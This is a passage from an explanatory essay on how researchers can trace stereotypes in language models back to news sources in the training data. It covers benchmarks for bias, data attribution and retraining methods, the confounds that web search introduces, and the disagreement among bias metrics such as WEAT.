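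How biased news coverage looks depends on the benchmark. *The Gender Gap Tracker*, a program that counts who gets quoted on seven Canadian news sites, found that women made up less than 30 percent of sources between October 2018 and September 2020. That is far below their share of the population, but it may be closer to their share of the ministers, police chiefs and executives whom reporters tend to quote. Comparing outlets with each other avoids some of this difficulty. CBC News and HuffPost Canada had a more even balance of men and women than the other five. Canadian society can't explain that difference, because all seven covered the same country over the same two years, though the outlets' mix of topics might.

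Crime statistics are harder to use than a census, because they leave out unreported crimes and depend partly on whom the police stop. Researchers can also easily pick the wrong figure. Suppose that teenagers commit 10 percent of a town's violent crimes but make up 30 percent of the suspects in its newspaper. The newspaper exaggerates their share of crime threefold. But if 50 of the town's 10,000 teenagers committed a violent crime last year, a model asked for many stories about ordinary teenagers should make the teenager a violent criminal in about 0.5 percent of them. Even a newspaper that covered each group's crimes in proportion would be a poor guide to that rate.

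Some stereotypes, such as that of the sullen teenager, have no benchmark. Guilbeault and colleagues chose to study age because it is objective. They point out that stereotypes also include value judgements, such as the belief that one group is superior to another, and that researchers still disagree about how to measure a trait like intelligence. Without a benchmark, researchers can compare newspapers with novels or teenagers' own accounts, but they can't treat any of these as the truth.

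### When several sources share an association

Novels and films contain many of the same stereotypes as newspapers. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *The Cinderella Complex*, studied 7,226 books, 6,087 film synopses and 1,109 film scripts, and found that female characters depended emotionally on male ones. *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men* reports that in web text, the word "people" is closer in meaning to words for men than to words for women, and that the same pattern appears in more technical writing, such as medical research and clinical notes. Deleting every newspaper from a corpus would leave all these sources in place, along with the forums and pornographic pages that also describe teenagers.

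An invented example shows how this can hide a source's influence. A corpus has sentences that begin "The teenager", with 1,000 from newspapers, 1,000 from crime novels and 100 from diaries. The next word is "died" in 40 percent of those from newspapers, 40 percent of those from crime novels and none of those from diaries.

| Text in the corpus (all numbers invented) | Sentences | "Died" comes next | Probability of "died" |
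|---|---|---|---|
| Newspapers, novels and diaries | 2,100 | 800 | 0.38 |
| Novels and diaries | 1,100 | 400 | 0.36 |
| Newspapers and diaries | 1,100 | 400 | 0.36 |
| Diaries only | 100 | 0 | 0.00 |

Removing either the newspapers or the novels alone lowers the probability by less than 0.02, but removing both lowers it by 0.38. A researcher who tested one source at a time would conclude that neither mattered, although the two together account for every death.

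How much of the 0.38 is due to the newspapers? With the novels already in the corpus, adding the newspapers raises the probability by 0.017. Without the novels, it raises it by 0.364. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing credit, averages the two:

$$\frac{0.017+0.364}{2}\approx 0.19.$$

The novels also get 0.19, so the shares add up to the total. This is a reasonable way to divide responsibility or a licence fee. But a developer deciding whether to drop newspapers needs the smaller figure, because dropping them would change the model by only 0.017.

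Real models show the same effect with near-copies of a text. In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) further trained 1,000 copies of a small language model, each on a random half of 1,500 question-and-answer records. This let them compare models that had seen a record with models that had not. 1,000 of the records were unique, and the other 500 came in sets of five that differed by about a word.

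Training on a unique record lowered the model's error on that record by 1.41 on average. The reduction was only 0.50 for a record with near-copies, because models trained without one version had usually been trained on others. Yet the models reproduced answers with near-copies more closely, scoring 0.36 for overlap with the original wording, compared with 0.07 for unique answers. Testing one copy at a time therefore made the texts that the models reproduced better look less important.

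Repetition also reduces the accuracy of methods that estimate influence without retraining. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on invented facts, so they knew which documents stated each fact. When only one document stated a fact, a common method called TRAK ranked that document first about 90 percent of the time. When 50 differently worded documents stated the fact, TRAK's top 50 included fewer than 5 of them on average. The success rate of EK-FAC, the method Grosse and colleagues used on large models, fell less, from 70 to 45 percent.

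Part of the problem lies in the usual measure of a model's error, called cross-entropy. Influence methods look at how strongly a document would push the model's parameters. If the model already gives a word the probability $p$, that push is

$$\nabla L_{\text{CE}}=(1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{nlo}},$$

where $L_{\text{nlo}}$ is another measure of error, based on the odds of the word. At $p=0.99$, the factor $1-p$ shrinks the push to a hundredth. A model that has read the same thing many times will predict it confidently, so the words that matter most can get almost no credit.

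Yu and colleagues switched to the odds-based measure and counted only the highest-scoring words in each document, which raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points across several methods. But they tested this on invented facts, which are an easy case because the correct source documents are known. Nobody has such a list of documents for a bias, such as a model's belief that teenagers are violent.

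Adding up separate influence estimates for thousands of articles can overstate their combined effect. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) warns that such sums ignore how training examples interact and can count near-duplicates several times.

A sounder approach is to remove whole groups of text and retrain, for example without the newspapers, then without the crime novels, then without both. *DATE-LM* (2025) uses group removal to test influence methods on facts. Its developers planted errors in the training data, such as "Canada" in place of "Italy", then removed the ten examples that each method ranked highest for each subject. After retraining, the model repeated the errors less often, and the influence methods worked better than simpler ways of choosing what to remove. However, a stereotype may have millions of sources instead of the few behind a planted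 error.

### Text with no known origin

One 61-word sentence appears 61,036 times in C4, according to *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026). If a model repeated that sentence, nobody could tell from the corpus who wrote it first. Removing the original author's website would leave 61,035 copies, if the original was in the corpus at all. The state-written Chinese articles spread similarly, mostly to sites with no obvious link to the government or the press.

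Researchers can deal with direct copying by grouping all the near-copies of a report and removing the whole group. They can then check a dated newspaper archive to see whether the newspaper published the report first. Removing the whole group comes closer to showing what the model would be like if the newspaper had never written the report. If researchers remove only the newspaper's own pages, they learn only what the model would be like if the crawler had skipped that website.

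Ideas can also spread without anyone copying text. Guilbeault and colleagues had 459 Americans search online for pictures of either occupations or unrelated things such as apples. People who picked an image of a woman for an occupation then guessed its workers' age to be 1.75 years lower, on average, than the comparison group did. They chose the images themselves, so some may already have thought of the job as a young woman's. But if pictures or articles do change people's beliefs, those people may later express the beliefs in their own words on a blog or forum, and a search for matching text would not lead back to the original.

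Outsiders can't search the training data of commercial models, so researchers have to use open corpora as a substitute. Some evidence supports this. Ceron and colleagues found that the political stances in four open pretraining corpora had an average correlation of 0.96 with each other, so a closed corpus filtered from the same web probably leans in much the same direction. But its stances may differ in strength, as the open corpora's did on foreign and economic policy, and it may contain newspaper archives that the developer licensed privately.

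Open models are also less independent of each other than they look. Olmo 3 shares seven training datasets with SmolLM3 and seven with Marin-8B. If all three models stereotyped migrants in the same way, that might count as one piece of evidence rather than three.

### The same text can give different results

A corpus alone doesn't determine the bias of a model trained on it, even if the corpus is fully open. In *Are We Consistently Biased?*, Lauscher and Glavaš (2019) ran WEAT on several sets of embeddings, changing either the training text or the method while keeping the other the same. The table shows three of their tests. CBOW is a version of word2vec, and fastText is a related method that also uses parts of words.

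| Groups and attributes | Common Crawl, GloVe | Tweets, GloVe | Wikipedia, GloVe | Wikipedia, CBOW | Wikipedia, fastText |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male and female names, career and family | 1.9 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| European American and African American names, pleasant and unpleasant | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.2 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Young and old people's names, pleasant and unpleasant | 1.3 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.1 | −0.6 |

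The choice of method affected the results for race and age more than the choice of text did, but it hardly affected the results for careers. GloVe showed a strong racial bias in Wikipedia, while the other two methods showed no significant bias in the same articles. Switching from Wikipedia to the wider web changed GloVe's result only a little.

Caliskan and colleagues found weaker racial and age bias in Google News embeddings than in Common Crawl embeddings. But the Google News embeddings were trained with word2vec and the Common Crawl ones with GloVe. Much of the difference probably comes from the training method, so it is weak evidence about newsrooms.

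Chance matters too, because identical training runs give different scores. If $\delta$ is an article's effect on the score and $\sigma$ the standard deviation between runs, then detecting the effect with reasonable confidence takes about

$$n\approx 2\left(\frac{2\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

training runs with the article and as many without it. For the most influential *New York Times* article that Brunet and colleagues found ($\delta=0.006$, $\sigma=0.124$), that comes to roughly 3,400 of each. With the ten original and five retrained embeddings that the team had for each batch of articles, the smallest detectable change is about 0.14. Small groups of articles may well have real effects that no affordable experiment could detect.

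Training a large language model even twice may cost too much. A cheaper option is to repeat only the continued pretraining, with several random starting points for each outlet, and check whether models trained on different outlets differ more than repeat runs on the same outlet. Model size also matters, since Choenni and colleagues found that base and large versions of the same model could disagree almost completely about social groups. A finding about a finished chatbot is weak evidence of newspapers' influence until someone has tested the same model before post-training. Of the three model families that Ceron and colleagues studied, only Olmo 3 came with the data and saved versions needed to follow a bias through every stage of training.

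### Old training or this morning's news?

Many assistants can search the web before they answer. If someone asks an assistant about teenagers in a town where a stabbing took place the night before, and it describes them as violent, that description may come from its training or from that morning's headlines. Only an association from training would also affect a short story or job reference that the assistant wrote without searching.

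The simplest test is to ask the question many times both with and without web search. If the violence disappears without search, the retrieved articles were probably responsible. Researchers can also keep search on and replace the articles with ones about a school play, or repeat the question over several weeks. A fixed version of a model has parameters that don't change, so if its answers change with the headlines, search is the likely reason.

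Removing one article at a time is a poor way to find the source of a bias, because ten search results may all repeat the same agency report. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) found this problem in models that answer questions about long documents. In 41 to 56 percent of questions whose answer appeared in several places, hiding one passage made it look unnecessary, although hiding every copy of the fact changed the answer.

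A link to a news article at the end of an answer isn't proof either, because an assistant can cite a page that made no difference to what it wrote. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) measures whether a retrieved passage or search result influenced an answer, then trains the model to report the result. In the training examples, the model states which source it relied on and that it would have answered differently without it. This would be useful for news, but the method covers only information supplied with the question, so it can't identify which newspapers the model learned from in training.

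Search can also amplify a bias from training. A model that already associates teenagers with crime might search for "teenagers crime" when asked about teenagers in general, or pick out the one violent story from ten results. Turning search off would make the answer milder, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that training did not contribute to the bias. To check for this, researchers could give two models the same set of articles and compare what each one takes from them.

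### Measures of bias that disagree

Tracing a bias to its source requires a way to measure it, and different measures can point to different sources. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested whether WEAT scores predict how fairly a program behaves. They deliberately made embeddings more or less biased, measured each with WEAT, and then used them in programs that work out whom a pronoun refers to (as in "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming") and programs that detect hateful tweets.

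Across hundreds of models, the two kinds of measurement agreed moderately well in a few set-ups, but in most they had no relationship or a negative one. The researchers also wrote a new Spanish WEAT for attitudes to migrants, using names that people associate with lower or higher social class. Its scores did not reliably predict how well a program would detect hate speech against migrants, so an embedding could score as less biased against migrants without improving that detection.

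WEAT was popular at the time partly because it is easy to run. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues cite a 2020 survey by Blodgett and colleagues, which found that a third of papers on bias in language technology were about word embeddings. The survey also described the field as "rife with unstated assumptions". One was that a better score on an embedding test would mean a fairer program.

Later work suggests that the measures agree better when they cover the same thing. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with matching word lists. WEAT scores then correlated moderately to highly with bias in the pronoun task, but still little or not at all with bias in hate speech detection. Even with an embedding that had a WEAT score of zero, the program's accuracy on stereotypical sentences differed from its accuracy on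 other sentences by about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Larger language models have the same problem. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) compared several measures with the bias of five models that guessed people's occupations from their biographies. A variant of WEAT tracked that bias closely, while CrowS-Pairs, a popular set of stereotyped sentence pairs, tracked it less closely. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) examined a measure that had correlated strongly with models' behaviour when researchers used the same dataset for both. With a different dataset, the measure explained only 2.5 percent of the variation in behaviour. The title of a more recent paper, *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026), suggests that the problem persists.

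Suppose removing a newspaper from the training data halves a model's WEAT score but doesn't change its hiring recommendations. The newspaper contributed to one measure of bias but not the other, so the claim that it "made the model biased" is too vague to be true or false. A claim about a specific behaviour can be tested, for example that the newspaper's articles doubled the share of the model's stories about teenagers that involve violence. Researchers should choose the behaviour before looking for its source. Otherwise they can keep trying measures until they find one that the newspaper affects.

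Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues object to using WEAT to judge models, but they still recommend it for describing bias in human writing. The changing associations with Islam in the *New York Times*, for example, remain evidence about the newspaper, but they are much weaker evidence about how a model trained on it would treat Muslims.

### Comparing the research designs

Each kind of study leaves different explanations open, so combining two or three kinds makes a stronger case than a larger study of one kind. For instance, an audit could establish that a chatbot stereotypes a group, and a retraining experiment on an open model could then test whether news is a plausible cause.

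| Design | Example | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of outputs | Wolfe and colleagues on teenagers | How a model portrays a group, even if its training text is secret | Many different sources could have led to the same output |
| Corpus comparison | Lauscher and Glavaš on web text, Wikipedia and tweets | Whether a model could learn an association from a given kind of text | The corpora also differ in topic, date and size, and a model trained on all of them may have learned it from any |
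| Correlation | Ceron and colleagues on political stances | Whether a model and its training text lean the same way | No evidence of cause, and other corpora may fit just as well |
| Continued pretraining | Choenni and colleagues on five news outlets | That an outlet's articles can change a model | The model reads the articles last and with nothing mixed in, which probably exaggerates their effect |
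| Removal and retraining | Brunet and colleagues on the *New York Times* | How much a model changes when part of its training text is missing | Very expensive for large models, and misleading if other sources contain the same association |
| Influence estimates | Grosse and colleagues on large language models | Which documents probably affected an answer, without retraining | Approximate, and less reliable when many documents make the same point |
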